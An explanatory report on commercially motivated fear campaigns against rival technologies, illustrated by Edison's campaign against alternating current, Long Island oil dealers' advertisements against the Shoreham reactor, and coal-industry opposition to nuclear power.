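# Industry-led fear campaigns against new technologies, and how to tell warranted warnings from commercial ones

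## What is an industry-led fear campaign, and why would a company advertise a danger?

An *industry-led fear campaign* is an organised effort, paid for or directed by firms with a stake in the outcome, to raise public or official alarm about a technology. Heating-oil dealers on Long Island, New York, ran one while the local gas and electricity utility, the Long Island Lighting Company (LILCO), was building a nuclear reactor at Shoreham. Their trade association, the Oil Heat Institute of Long Island, took out a series of newspaper advertisements. In one full-page advertisement, which it signed in its own name, the association printed a map of the island with an atomic symbol on the site and told readers that LILCO was building a nuclear plant "in your backyard". It warned that a reactor accident could be "far more terrible than anything in history" and asked readers to sign a petition to the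 state legislature. Rod Adams reprints much of the text in Atomic Insights' *Selling “Clean, Natural Gas” By Casting Doubt On Nuclear Energy*. He manages a fund that invests in nuclear companies, which is a reason to be careful with his commentary, but much less so with the advertisement text he reprints.

The signature shows who paid for the page. Whether Shoreham endangered the people living near it depended on the plant's cooling system, its containment and the roads off the island, all of which would have been the same if a group with no commercial interest had bought the page.

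A *strategic alarm* is a claim of danger that someone makes or amplifies because it serves their commercial interest, whether or not the claim is true. A *warranted concern* is a claim of danger that the evidence available at the time justified, whoever made it. A claim can be both, as when an oil dealer repeats a sound finding about reactor cooling in order to sell more oil. A warranted concern can still prove wrong if later research rules out the danger, and people with no evidence sometimes guess right.

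*Manufactured doubt* is the reverse tactic, in which a firm pays to make a well-supported danger look uncertain or exaggerated. Tobacco is the standard example. Researchers published the first solid evidence of smoking's health risks in 1950, and according to the 2026 article *Social Studies of Science and denialism*, the industry almost immediately began funding studies designed to contradict it.

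Raising alarm and sowing doubt both work by changing how probable officials think a danger is. In the lobbying model of *Merchants of Doubt* (2016), an economics working paper, the policymaker bears a fixed cost of taking action. Such an official will act only if the danger seems probable enough to justify that cost. Suppose a ban would cost $20 million and would prevent $100 million of harm if the danger is real. The official should then act once the probability passes 20 per cent. A manufacturer who opposes the ban can prevent it by lowering the official's estimate from 30 per cent to 15, without proving the product safe. A competitor who wants the ban has to raise the estimate, perhaps only slightly.

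A fear campaign can come from an *incumbent*, the firm or industry that holds a market, or from a *challenger*, one trying to enter that market or enlarge its share. In home heating, the oil dealers, who told readers they had supplied Long Island for three generations, were the incumbent, and LILCO, which wanted to sell electric heat, was the challenger.

### The profit in a rival's costs

Most advertising praises the advertiser's own product. An advertisement that makes people afraid of a rival technology also benefits everyone else who sells a substitute for it. If a single oil dealer frightened a thousand households away from nuclear electricity, only a few of them would become his customers. This is one reason trade associations often place such advertisements. The Long Island institute represented 225 businesses, which could share both the cost and the new customers.

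The company gains directly when buyers avoid the product it warns about. It can also gain if public alarm leads officials to adopt rules that make the product more expensive or keep it off the market. Economists have studied this second kind of gain closely. They call it *raising rivals' costs*, which means that a firm gains by supporting a rule or a public fear that burdens its competitors more than itself.

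The phrase "raising rivals' costs" comes from a short antitrust paper of that title by Salop and Scheffman (1983). The older worry in antitrust was predatory pricing, in which a firm sells at a loss until its competitor fails and then tries to recover the money. Salop and Scheffman argued that raising a competitor's costs works better. The firm sacrifices no profit at the start and needs no deep reserves. It gains even if the competitor stays in business, because a competitor with higher costs produces less, which lets the price rise. They listed government regulation among the means, and wrote that a mandatory product standard could shut rivals out while being "virtually costless" to the firm behind it.

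Suppose a product sells for $20. One firm, the sponsor, sells 50,000 units a year, and a group of smaller rivals together sells another 50,000. The sponsor campaigns for a safety rule that would cost it $1 a unit, because its factory already does most of what the rule requires, and would cost the rivals $3 a unit.

| | Sponsor | Rivals |
|---|---|---|
| Extra cost per unit | $1 | $3 |
| Rise in the market price | $2 | $2 |
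| Change in earnings per unit | +$1 | −$1 |
| Units sold | 50,000, as before | 47,500, down from 50,000 |

The price rises by $2 rather than the full $3 because demand falls as it rises. This example assumes that buyers buy 0.25 per cent less for every 1 per cent rise in price, and that rivals cut output by 1 per cent for every 1 per cent fall in what they keep per unit after paying for compliance. At $22, buyers want 97,500 units. The rivals keep $19 a unit, so they make 47,500, and the sponsor makes the other 50,000. The higher price buyers pay leaves the sponsor $50,000 a year better off.

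That is the gain before any lost sales, and the sponsor may well lose some to the scare. If it had been earning $4 a unit and now earns $5, it still comes out ahead if it loses less than a fifth of its customers. If buyers had cut their purchases by 1 per cent for each 1 per cent rise in price, the price would have risen by only $1, which is the sponsor's own extra cost, and the campaign would have earned nothing. In general, according to Salop and Scheffman, the strategy is profitable if the price that the sponsor can charge at its old output rises by more than its own average cost.

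So a firm that asks for a rule that costs it money may still be acting in its own interest. The oil dealers were in a simpler position than the sponsor in the example, since reactor safety rules would not have raised the cost of delivering oil. Even a firm in the industry that people are being warned about can sometimes benefit, as when a cigarette maker hints that other brands irritate the throat.

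### Bootleggers and Baptists

Financial interest alone is rarely enough to get a law passed. The economist Bruce Yandle described how he came to see this in *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983). He joined a federal economic council in 1976 to review proposed regulations, expecting to teach regulators some economics and to have industry on his side against costly rules. But the industry representatives he met did not always oppose the rules, and occasionally feared that he would succeed in getting rid of them.

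His explanation took its name from laws in parts of the United States that closed bars and liquor stores on Sundays. Baptists campaigned for these laws because they thought Sunday drinking was wrong. Bootleggers, who sold liquor illegally, supported them because the laws closed their legal competitors for one day a week. *Bootleggers and Baptists* has since become the usual name for a coalition in which one party wants a rule on principle and another profits from it. The two parties need each other, and the economist Dwight Lee notes in *Bootleggers, Baptists, Anger, and Voters* that the bootleggers' financial interest alone might not have been enough to win a ban. Yandle's idea differs a little from *regulatory capture*, the steering of regulation towards the regulated industry's interest, because in his account the sincere campaigners help to win the rule.

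Yandle, in *Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect* (1999), added that the two groups disagree over details. Baptists might welcome a ban on drinking on Sundays, but bootleggers would not, since they "want to limit competition, not intake". His example from the 1970s is a clean-air law that required costly scrubbers on every new coal-fired power plant, whether or not the plant burned dirty coal. Environmental groups mostly approved. So did the producers of high-sulphur coal in the eastern states, because the law removed the main selling point of their western competitors, whose coal was cleaner. His example from the 1990s is close to the arithmetic above. Protection of the northern spotted owl restricted logging on 320,000 acres belonging to the timber company Weyerhaeuser, and on more than five million acres of federal forest that other loggers relied on. Lumber prices soared, and Weyerhaeuser's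 profit for the first quarter of 1992 was 81 per cent higher than a year earlier. These figures show that the company gained, but not that it had campaigned for the restrictions.

A bootlegger's support for a Sunday ban is little evidence that the Baptists are right about Sunday drinking. He earns the same extra money from the ban whether or not the drinking is harmful, so he will back the law in either case. He may prefer to join a cause that already persuades people, and persuasive causes may be true more often than unpersuasive ones, but the link is weak, and his money can make a poor argument persuasive. Yandle's own material includes a case in which the argument was sound even though the motive was commercial. In 1998, American corn growers took up global warming as an argument for keeping a subsidy for ethanol fuel, and the planet was in fact warming.

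Such coalitions are also too common to be strong evidence for or against a regulation. Yandle wrote that once one knows the theory, bootleggers and Baptists turn up everywhere. *Bootleggers & Baptists* (2018), in which another regulatory economist tests the theory against experience in several administrations, calls the phenomenon universal. If nearly every lasting regulation has its bootleggers, good ones have them too. Their presence is more useful as a reason to check a regulation's details, since a scrubber requirement, for example, may benefit coal producers more than it improves the air.

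### Borrowed voices

The oil dealers signed their page, but other sponsors prefer the *third-party technique*, in which an apparently independent person or group delivers a message that an interested firm paid for or shaped. Metro Times, a Detroit weekly, quotes the public-relations executive Merrill Rose's definition: "Put your words in someone else's mouth." Rose's firm had commissioned a survey in which 89 per cent of respondents expressed trust in "independent experts", which explains the technique's appeal. The messenger may be a scientist who signs a letter drafted by a company's lawyers, or a *front group*, an organisation that firms create or fund while hiding or playing down the connection.

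*The Influence of Corporate Front-Group Stealth Campaigns* (Pfau, Haigh and colleagues, 2007) reports an experiment in which front-group campaigns turned opinion against the targeted issue, at least in the short term, and improved people's view of the front group. When the researchers exposed the deception, those gains disappeared and people thought worse of the corporate sponsor. A sponsor therefore has good reason to keep the arrangement secret. *Poisoning the Well* reports two survey experiments in which participants who learned that a local advocacy group was a front also lost trust in advocacy groups that had done nothing similar.

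### Paid for, and true?

Treating payment and truth as separate questions gives four possibilities.

| | The danger was real | The danger was not real, or the claim greatly overstated it |
|---|---|---|
| **An interested firm paid for or directed the warning** | Paid for and true | Paid for and false |
| **No interested firm did** | Unpaid and true | Unpaid and false |

Paid warnings can be true because competitors have a motive to look for a product's faults and the technical knowledge to find them, and because a true accusation is harder to rebut. They can also be false, because the sponsor's profit depends on what people believe, and the claim may be disproved only after the rule it supported is in place. Unpaid warnings are true when doctors, residents or scientists notice a hazard that nobody profits from announcing. They can be false when honest people misread thin evidence, or reasonably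 decide that missing a real danger would be worse than raising a *false alarm*, a warning that led to action and that later evidence overturned.

This report considers each warning separately, because a single controversy can include both paid and unpaid critics, as the one over the Shoreham nuclear plant did. *Showdown at Shoreham* (Davis, 2018) describes how a citizens' group, the Lloyd Harbor Study Group, fought the plant at its licensing hearings in 1970. Its account draws on a hostile brochure from LILCO, the utility building the plant. Manufactured doubt is not one of the four kinds of warning, because it denies a danger. It still matters here because a well-funded denial can make a true warning look false for decades.

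Placing a warning in the top or bottom row takes documentary evidence about money, because a plausible motive is easy to find. Oil dealers stood to gain from fear of the Shoreham plant, and LILCO, which had to finish building it, stood to gain from calm, so an argument based on financial interest alone would count against both.

Documents can establish more. Some prove that an advertiser had a commercial stake, and others prove that it paid, as the signature on the Shoreham page does. In a 1979 case over free gas connections for new customers, reported by the law database Leagle, a New York court described the Long Island Lighting Company (LILCO) as the "largest competitor" in home heating of an association of some 300 Long Island oil dealers. LILCO told the US Supreme Court the same year that it was "in direct competition with fuel oil dealers", and complained that the state had banned its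 advertisements for electric heat but not the dealers'.

Intent is the hardest part to prove, and proving it usually takes documents that the company never meant to publish. *Hiding in the Shadows* (Velicer and Glantz, 2015) uses once-secret company files to show that Philip Morris hired a public-relations firm to build a coalition against a 1996 Massachusetts plan to make cigarette companies disclose their ingredients. The coalition was told to say that the rules would hurt the state's economy and that other industries would be next. Tobacco companies had also long sponsored programmes to discourage young people from smoking. These might have seemed well-intentioned, but internal documents revealed that their real purpose was to fight regulation, according to the 2025 article *Why addressing conflicts of interest is essential to progress*.

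Without such papers, the inference is weaker. *New image, same tactics*, a 2024 article on vaping, argues that Philip Morris International indirectly used an Australian retailers' association to lobby for legal e-cigarettes. It links the two through a public-relations firm that had contracts with Philip Morris International and signed one worth 250,000 Australian dollars with the association. This link is suggestive and would justify asking for the correspondence, but two clients can use the same firm without coordinating.

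The Long Island records also do not establish intent. They prove that the dealers paid and had a business to protect. But the dealers also worked on the island, a few minutes from the reactor by their own account, and may have been as frightened of it as anyone who signed the petition.

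## Was alternating current as dangerous as Edison's side said?

Thomas Edison and his allies were right that high-voltage lighting wires were killing people in American cities in the late 1880s, and that alternating current was more dangerous than direct current at the same voltage. But they went well beyond their evidence when they claimed that only a limit on voltage could make alternating current safe. Such a limit would have crippled Edison's main competitor. Their campaign, part of what historians call the war of the currents, peaked from 1888 to 1890. Some of the campaigners' private letters survive, so we know much more about the money and intent behind it than we do in the case of the Long Island oil dealers.

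### Two ways to light a city

Edison opened his first central power station in New York in 1882. It supplied direct current, which flows in one direction, at 110 volts. Voltage is the electrical pressure that drives a current through a wire or a body. Edison chose 110 volts because higher voltages made his lamps unsteady and shocks worse, as Millard explains in *Thomas Edison, The Battle of the Systems*. But at 110 volts, sending power more than about a mile required copper conductors so thick that nobody could afford them. Edison's later three-wire system extended the range, but not past about six miles.

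Alternating current reverses direction many times a second, which allows a transformer to raise or lower its voltage. George Westinghouse, a Pittsburgh manufacturer, opened his first commercial alternating-current station in Buffalo in November 1886. His street wires ran at 1,000 volts, and a transformer cut this to 50 volts before the current entered a house.

The higher voltage saved copper. A line delivers power equal to its voltage times its current, and the heat it wastes rises with the square of the current. So a company that lowers the voltage must send more current to deliver the same power, and buy much thicker wire to keep its losses the same.

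| Voltage on the street wire | Current needed to deliver 10 kilowatts | Copper needed for the same loss (1,000 volts = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 (Westinghouse) | 10 amperes | 1 |
| 300 (the limit Edison's allies proposed) | 33 amperes | 11 |
| 110 (Edison's original system) | 91 amperes | 83 |

A 300-volt limit on alternating current would have taken away most of Westinghouse's advantage, but it would have cost Edison nothing because his system never went above about 220 volts. The limit's main advocate, the engineer Harold P. Brown, told the public that it would require only about twice as much additional wire. That is roughly correct if each wire carries no more current for its thickness than before, but the companies would then have lost more than three times as much power as heat.

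### Dogs, calves and an electric chair

The Edison Electric Light Company opened the attack itself in February 1888 with a pamphlet called *A Warning*, which had an appendix listing people killed by alternating current, according to *The Parrot and the Igloo*, a history of climate-change denial that begins with the electrical industry.

That spring the newspapers took up the subject. Lighting companies in New York had strung high-voltage wires on poles already crowded with telegraph, telephone and alarm lines, many of them abandoned by defunct companies. On 15 April a broken telegraph wire touching a lighting line killed a 15-year-old boy. A clerk and a lineman died in similar ways within weeks. The lighting lines involved belonged to companies that lit the streets with arc lamps, not to Westinghouse.

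Brown, who was largely self-taught and had worked for an arc-lighting company, wrote a letter to the New York Evening Post on 5 June 1888 that blamed the deaths on the companies' stinginess and singled out alternating current. Two days later Westinghouse wrote to Edison, recalling a tour of Edison's works and inviting him to Pittsburgh, so the two men were still on cordial terms. Other engineers answered Brown before the city's Board of Electrical Control. *Harold P. Brown and the Executioner's Current* (Hughes 1958), the standard scholarly account, notes that Brown held patents for running household-type lamps on the same high-voltage circuits as arc lamps. Brown replied that he had taken his converter off the market by 1883 and had never meant such voltages to enter homes.

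By his own account, Harold Brown wanted to defend his reputation, so he set out to measure the voltage at which each current kills. He went to Edison, whom he said he had never met, to borrow instruments. Edison offered his private laboratory and the help of his electrician, Arthur Kennelly.

Brown held his first public demonstration on 30 July 1888 at Columbia College in New York. He gave a caged dog shocks of direct current up to 1,000 volts, which it survived, and then killed it with 330 volts of alternating current. Critics objected that the first shocks had weakened the animal. Four days later he killed three more dogs with about 300 volts of alternating current alone. That answered the objection, but without direct-current shocks the test no longer compared the two currents. Critics then said that dogs weigh less than people. In December, at Edison's laboratory in New Jersey, Brown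 and Kennelly killed several calves and a horse with alternating current at 700 volts or a little more, again without testing direct current for comparison.

The only test that compared the two currents used a single animal that was already injured. None of the public demonstrations compared the currents customers would have at home, which were 50 volts of alternating current from Westinghouse and 110 or more volts of direct current from Edison. In a letter to the New York Post in December 1888, which ran as a paid advertisement, Westinghouse objected that the experimenters had wetted large electrodes and placed them so that the current ran through the brain and spine, whereas accidental shocks usually enter through the hand. He was right that this lowered the voltage needed to kill, but he overstated his case when he wrote that people in ordinary health could withstand more than 1,000 volts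 without lasting harm.

Later physiological research has upheld Brown's basic finding. Alternating current at roughly the frequencies power companies use makes muscles clench, so a victim may be unable to let go. It can also throw the heart into a fatal rhythm at a fraction of the current needed with direct current. The French physiologist Arsène d'Arsonval, who had no stake in either American company, reached a similar conclusion in 1889.

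New York had meanwhile passed a law, in force from 1 January 1889, that replaced hanging with electrocution but did not specify the type of current. The Medico-Legal Society, a body of doctors and lawyers, appointed a committee to recommend a method. Its chairman, Dr Frederick Peterson, had assisted Brown at Columbia. The committee recommended alternating current, and the society adopted its report on 12 December 1888. Official-looking endorsements like this make the third-party technique useful, and Brown used this one at once. In a circular that month, he described the current as fit for "execution purposes", urged readers to help keep the "executioner's current" out of homes and streets, and asked for legislation to cap it at 300 volts. He also challenged Westinghouse, who did not accept, to a public duel in which each man would take a shock at the same voltage for the same number of seconds,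 Westinghouse from alternating current and Brown from direct current.

In the spring of 1889 the state authorised Brown to buy the generators for its first executions, and he bought Westinghouse machines. The first person executed with them was William Kemmler, a convicted murderer, at Auburn Prison on 6 August 1890. The first shock lasted about 17 seconds and left him breathing, so the executioners applied a second, longer one. Brown had told the public that alternating current at a sixth of the companies' voltage would "produce instant death", but Kemmler's execution showed that even a far higher voltage, applied through electrodes strapped to the head and back, might not kill instantly.

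### What the stolen letters prove

On 25 August 1889 the New York Sun printed forty-five letters to and from Brown, and its editorial accused him of being the paid agent of a conspiracy against Westinghouse. Brown went to the district attorney and offered $500 for information that would convict whoever had opened his desk, the New York Journal reported in *His Desk Robbed*. Hughes considers it good evidence of the letters' authenticity that Brown called them stolen rather than forged.

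Transcriptions of several letters are in the Thomas A. Edison Papers at Rutgers University. On 19 February 1889 Frank Hastings, secretary and treasurer of the Edison Electric Light Company, sent Brown a list of Missouri state officials and suggested that he send each of them a pamphlet. On 17 March Brown wrote to Edison about Scranton, Pennsylvania, which had hired him as an expert to inspect its street lighting. Brown had used his report to press for an ordinance against high-voltage alternating current, and he asked Edison for a line or two to show the mayor, so that he could add Scranton to the list of cities that had excluded it. Edison replied on 22 March with a signed testimonial. Scranton was paying for independent advice from a consultant who was coordinating with one of the competing firms.

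In the most revealing letter, on 27 March, Brown asked Edison for support. He wanted $5,000 to buy Westinghouse generators for the executions and to run a public test of their efficiency. Under his plan, the Thomson-Houston Company, another electrical manufacturer, would appear to be behind the work. He wrote that the scheme would let him use the Board of Health to shut off the state's overhead alternating-current circuits and would "head off investors". Edison company officials did not want to go ahead without Edison's approval, so Brown asked him for it. Eight days later Brown challenged Westinghouse to the efficiency test and promised him a large advertisement "at my expense".

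All of this evidence comes from stolen copies published in a hostile newspaper, and Hughes could not find the original of the published letter to Edison in the inventor's archive. But papers from Edison's own files support it. Brown wrote to Edison on 13 May that, thanks to Edison's note to "Mr. Johnson", he had arranged the matter and supplied the state with Westinghouse generators. Edward Johnson was president of the Edison Electric Light Company. Edison read the letter, since he wrote a comment in the margin and told Kennelly to reply. Hastings had arranged the use of the laboratory for the December 1888 experiments. In a July 1889 letter, kept in the laboratory's letterbook, Kennelly encouraged Brown to attack a critic's article.

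Together the papers show that the Edison company chose some of the targets for Brown's mailings, that Edison lent his name, staff and laboratory, and that one aim was to frighten investors away from a competitor. Edison and his electrician, Kennelly, also helped with Brown's testimony at a court hearing in the summer of 1889 on whether electrocution was a cruel punishment. At Edison's prompting, Kennelly wrote to Brown beforehand with an idea for rebutting the argument that the current would burn the prisoner's flesh, and Brown replied that he had used it in his testimony that morning. Edison testified at the same hearing and denied any close involvement with Brown, which is hard to reconcile with his intervention two months earlier.

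The letters do not show how much money Brown received. The note to Johnson probably released the $5,000, or some of it, but Brown's letter of thanks mentions no sum. A note of 15 May 1889 on the Edison company's letterhead refers to cash and a check, but the surviving transcription is addressed to Edison and gives neither an amount nor a purpose. Hughes thinks Brown's booklet of speeches and press cuttings must have been expensive to publish, but found no record of who paid.

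It is also unclear who started the campaign. Brown's first letter to the press predates any documented contact with Edison. He maintained that he had acted mainly to save lives, including in a magazine article published after the Sun's exposé. He may have begun as a sincere critic (a "Baptist" in Yandle's terms) whom the Edison company (the "bootlegger") then found useful.

### What killed people, and what would have stopped it

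Brown kept a list of deaths, which he sent to Edison on 22 October 1889 at Edison's request. He counted 10 deaths from electric lighting in 1886, 19 in 1887 and 42 in 1888, and blamed the increase on alternating current. He had collected the cases from newspapers and correspondents, and guessed that he had found little more than half of the deaths. Companies were also putting up many more wires of every kind in those years, so the totals cannot show how much of the rise was due to the type of current.

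Brown's list of recent cases is more useful. He himself attributed only ten of its eighteen entries to alternating current. Seven involved either an electric street railway or arc-lighting circuits, which used a high-voltage, uneven direct current, and he could not tell which current was responsible for the remaining one. About half of the dead were linemen or other employees of electrical and telephone companies. Most of the others were passers-by who touched a wire or a lamp in the street, and one was a child. No entry describes a customer who died at home from a household lamp.

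When Brown publicly claimed that alternating current had caused thirty deaths, Westinghouse's agents investigated and conceded that it might have caused one. Neither count came from a neutral investigator, but Brown's included names, dates and places that a reporter could check. The National Electric Light Association, a trade body, went further than Westinghouse and manufactured doubt by resolving unanimously that neither current was dangerous. Franklin Pope, one of the best-known engineers on the alternating-current side, was working for Westinghouse at the time of the Kemmler hearing. He died from an accidental alternating-current shock in 1895.

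Brown told Edison in November 1889 that a typical street accident happened when a dead telephone wire fell across a lighting wire and carried current down to whatever touched it. In Buffalo in February 1888, a railway porter, Isaac Horton, died when he took hold of the bridle of a horse that had stepped on such a wire. Brown added that a similar fault on an arc-lighting line would dim some of the lamps or make the station's regulator lower the voltage, while an alternating-current station could not detect it. If Brown was right, alternating current had a real disadvantage apart from its effect on the heart.

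The obvious answer was to bury the wires. Most European cities and Chicago already required this, but in New York opponents had tied up the effort in court. Then in October 1889 a lineman named John Feeks died on a pole in front of thousands of people. On 14 October the editor of the North American Review telegraphed Edison asking for an article on how to avoid the danger, and warned that by the next issue the public would probably have forgotten too much about the accident.

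In *The Dangers of Electric Lighting*, Edison argued that burying high-voltage wires would make them more dangerous. He wrote that no insulation could hold high voltage for long, so buried cables would leak, melt into neighbouring wires and carry a lethal current into homes through the telephone. The only remedy, he argued, was to restrict the voltage. He proposed a ceiling of 600 or 700 volts for direct current, but said he could not name a safe figure for alternating current and wanted to prohibit it entirely. He did disclose that his company owned patents for an alternating system and that he had protested against buying them.

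Some evidence supported his doubts about insulation. On 14 October, a few days after Feeks's death, the city's Health Department acted on a complaint from Brown and tested nine circuits at one station. Its experts used a voltmeter to measure the voltage between the earth and each circuit's terminals. They found 150 to 600 volts on every circuit, including four that were already underground, although ordinary tests had shown very good insulation. The department recommended a limit of about 250 volts, and the president of the Board of Health came round to Edison's view, according to the New York Sun's *Edison Predicted It*. But a voltmeter reading does not show how much current would flow through a person who touched the wire, which determines whether the shock kills.

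Edison's own experience was also a problem for his argument against burying wires. His company's mains were already underground, and he described a fault near Wall Street in which 110 volts had melted several feet of iron tubing and the paving stones above it. He called this an expense to the company and no danger to the public. The risk of current leaking from the street wire into the house also had an engineering solution. Elihu Thomson, the chief inventor at Thomson-Houston, had advised against alternating current on safety grounds until he invented a protective device for the transformer. His company began selling alternating-current equipment in 1887, a year before Brown's first letter.

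Westinghouse replied to Edison in the next issue, and The Westinghouse Legacy reproduces a 1 December 1889 New York Times review of both articles. He had already made his main argument, that the street current could never enter a house, in the 1888 letter. That was too strong, since insulation inside a transformer can fail. In another article in 1890, he proposed allowing only currents that a transformer had separated from the street mains to enter homes. This rule would have suited his system and burdened Edison's, whose wires ran straight from the street into the house. By then he was also paying for publicity, having hired a Pittsburgh newspaper reporter in October 1889.

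A voltage cap would have saved lives. So would burying the wires, removing the abandoned ones and inspecting the rest, and these measures would also have reduced the danger from the high-voltage arc circuits that killed about seven people on Brown's list. Political Capitalism's *Edison to Enron* compares a ban on alternating current to banning cars in favour of bicycles, because the technology was dangerous but improving. The comparison is a fair criticism of a permanent ban, but it is less convincing against a temporary limit in a city where the companies were fighting safety rules in court.

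### The law and the market

Brown and Edison won almost none of the restrictions they wanted. Brown had hoped that New York's legislature, Board of Electrical Control or Board of Health would outlaw high-voltage alternating current, but none did. In February 1890 Edison spoke in Virginia for a bill to restrict it. The bill failed after opponents pointed out that only two of the fourteen Virginia cities and towns with electricity used his system. New York City did act on the hazard itself after Feeks's death, cutting down large quantities of dangerous overhead wire once the courts had lifted an injunction that the lighting companies had obtained.

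The campaign did not stop customers from buying, either. Westinghouse claimed orders for 48,000 lights in October 1888 alone, while the Edison company had sold 44,000 in a year, and by 1889 his firm led the incandescent lighting business. In 1892 the Edison company merged with Thomson-Houston to form General Electric, which was soon making alternating-current equipment. The power station at Niagara Falls opened in 1895 using alternating current, and by 1917 more than 95 per cent of the electricity generated in the United States was alternating.

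Direct current lasted longer than those figures suggest. Millard shows that companies kept using it for local distribution and motors well into the twentieth century, but he attributes this to municipal politics and the advantages of direct current, not to fear. Physics World notes that Westinghouse came close to bankruptcy, but price-cutting and patent lawsuits were also hurting his company, so it is hard to say how much the scare contributed.

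### Marketing, delay or conviction

Hughes calls the affair a "macabre chapter in the history of marketing tactics", in which the direct-current side used the electric chair to discredit a better product. Brown's letters support his account of the tactics, but "marketing" is a slightly narrow word, because the letters are mostly about officials and investors and hardly mention householders.

The economist Paul David offers a different explanation in *Heroes, herds and hysteresis in technological history* (1992). He treats the campaign as a rational way of delaying alternating current. Edison's side could not expect to keep it out forever, but slowing its spread could protect the value of their holdings until they were ready to sell. This fits Brown's remarks about investors and an "approaching consolidation", and it fits Edison's departure from the industry in 1892. It also fits an 1888 letter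 in which Edison reminded Johnson that if they won their patent suits, they would be paid for every plant their rivals had sold, so waiting would favor them if the courts did. But Edison would also have left if he had simply lost the argument and his backers had pushed him aside, so the timing of his exit does not show which explanation is right.

The evidence that Edison believed his warnings comes mainly from what he did and wrote before he had much to gain. He had designed his system around low voltage years before Westinghouse entered the business. In 1886 he predicted privately that Westinghouse would "kill a customer within six months", as quoted in Time's *The great man regards his most famous invention*. He also opposed his own company's purchase of alternating-current patents, when selling the equipment would have been the easier way to compete. In February 1891, after the campaign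 had ended, he wrote to the financier Henry Villard that using alternating current for a proposed transmission line was "unworthy of practical men". That letter concerns engineering and cost, so it is better evidence that he held the system in contempt than that he feared it.

But on 30 October 1889, as his article on the dangers of electric lighting was appearing, Edison wrote to Edison General Electric that if it had to offer an alternating system, it should copy Westinghouse's as closely as possible. He argued that the public could then not blame the faults on differences in design, so "our condemnation of our own apparatus" would condemn Westinghouse's as well. The company did not intend to sell the equipment if it could avoid it. Edison may have been sincere about the danger, but he was also proposing to offer a product in order to discredit it, and he left that out of the article.

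## Who paid for the fear of nuclear power?

Companies selling rival fuels paid for some of the campaigning against nuclear power, though there is less evidence of this than many advocates of nuclear power claim. The American coal industry campaigned openly against nuclear power from 1958 to 1971, mostly by complaining about subsidies. Heating-oil dealers on Long Island bought advertisements that were plainly about danger. There is very little evidence for the best-known accusation, that an oil executive founded an environmental group to stop nuclear power. Critics who did not sell rival fuels had been fighting reactors since 1956, and the federal agency in charge gave them a lasting grievance by concealing its own accident estimates.

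### Coal against the atom

Between the end of the Second World War and 1960, the American coal industry's sales fell by about 30 per cent by weight. Railways had switched to diesel and households to oil and gas, so power stations were the only market still growing. Rod Adams, a nuclear investor, has collected newspaper reports and historians' accounts of the industry's response on his website, Atomic Insights, which also reprinted the oil dealers' page. Historians with no such investments give the same account, and Adams himself calls the coal campaign legitimate and open.

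In February 1958 the Southern Coal Producers Association asked Congress to end the civilian power programme of the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), the federal agency that both promoted and regulated nuclear power. The association's head, Joseph Moody, called the programme a "dismal failure" and a burden on taxpayers. The next year coal producers, railways, equipment makers, some electric utilities and the United Mine Workers formed a larger group, the National Coal Policy Conference, with Moody as president. In the 1960s it asked Congress to delay subsidised reactors and pressed the AEC to charge market prices for nuclear fuel.

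Most of this was an attack on a competitor's funding. It could have persuaded a congressman that reactors were wasteful, but it gave him no reason to fear them. The danger of reactors came up through the issue of insurance.

Reactor builders told the government in the 1950s that they could not go ahead without protection against the cost of a catastrophe. Private insurers offered $60 million of cover per plant, more than they had ever offered for any hazard, and in 1957 Congress added $500 million of government cover through the Price-Anderson Act. The law applied only to plants licensed before August 1967. When a New Jersey utility asked whether the law would protect a reactor due for completion in 1968, the Atomic Energy Commission proposed a short clarifying amendment. Representative John Saylor, from the coal country of western Pennsylvania, replied in March 1964 with a bill that would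 have denied cover to any plant without an operating licence by the deadline. He argued that taxpayers had no reason to insure plants that the industry insisted were safe.

An insurer can refuse to cover a catastrophic nuclear accident even if it considers one extremely unlikely. The AEC's 1957 accident study, WASH-740, put the chance of such an accident between one in 100,000 and one in a billion per reactor per year, and the property damage at up to $7 billion. Those figures imply an average annual loss of $7 to $70,000 per reactor, which any utility could have paid as a premium. But an insurer would have needed $7 billion on the day of the accident, and none had it. The probability estimates also differed by a factor of 10,000, and an insurer who could not tell whether the fair premium was $7 or $70,000 had a second reason to refuse coverage.

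The coal lobby also complained, with more justification, that victims could not sue anyone for losses above the $560 million of combined cover. The AEC answered that victims could appeal to Congress, which is a weaker protection than a legal claim. In 1964 David Cavers, a Harvard law professor, had pointed out that victims might also have to prove negligence in a state court first, and could end up with nothing. Congress largely fixed this in 1966 by arranging for plant owners to give up defences such as lack of negligence after a serious accident.

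### The estimate that stayed in the drawer

Saylor's bill failed, but the argument over it had an unintended effect. During the 1964 hearing on the AEC's amendment, Representative Chet Holifield asked the agency, almost in passing, to update the 1957 accident study before requesting an extension of the law. The fullest account of what followed is Walker's *Containing the Atom* (1992), the official history of nuclear regulation in those years. The AEC's successor employed Walker and later reprinted the book.

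The AEC gave the work to Brookhaven National Laboratory, which had produced the original. Some officials expected reassuring results, since engineers had learned a lot about reactors in seven years. But the new plants were several times larger and would contain much more radioactive material. The Brookhaven scientists assumed that the core melted, every safety system failed and a large hole opened in the containment building.

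| | 1957 study | 1964–65 update |
|---|---|---|
| Reactor assumed | 100 to 200 megawatts of electricity | 1,000 megawatts of electricity |
| Deaths in the worst case | 3,400 | up to 45,000 |
| Property damage in the worst case | $7 billion | $17 billion |
| Chance per reactor per year | between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion, by expert judgement | no more than 1 in 500, from operating records |

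The probability in the last row is an upper limit calculated by a consulting firm, the Planning Research Corporation. American reactors of all types had run for a total of 1,500 reactor-years (one reactor-year is one reactor operating for one year) without a catastrophe. If the yearly chance of a catastrophe had been 1 in 500 for each reactor, the probability of having none in that time would have been only about 5 per cent. The firm could therefore be 95 per cent sure that the true chance was no higher than 1 in 500. Its experts thought the chance was much lower, but they had too little data to show how much lower.

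These results were awkward for the AEC. If Brookhaven assumed that the safety systems worked, the damage outside the plant would be so small that Price-Anderson would look unnecessary, as the coal lobby claimed. If it assumed that they failed, opponents would have a terrible number to quote. Stanley Szawlewicz, an official in the division that promoted reactors, warned colleagues that critics, "including the coal lobby", would ignore any statement about how unlikely the worst case was. Walker writes that agency officials were particularly worried about coal. The Atomic Industrial Forum, an industry group, saw the drafts and urged the AEC to keep the results from the public.

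Brookhaven had already decided to leave out the deaths, because it considered the figure too uncertain and thought it would provoke an emotional reaction. The AEC then dropped the rest, and in June 1965 it sent Congress a two-page letter stating that a major accident was less likely than before but that its consequences could be "substantially more" than the 1957 study had shown. Commissioner James Ramey telephoned the editors of a trade journal that had found out about the study and persuaded them not to print anything.

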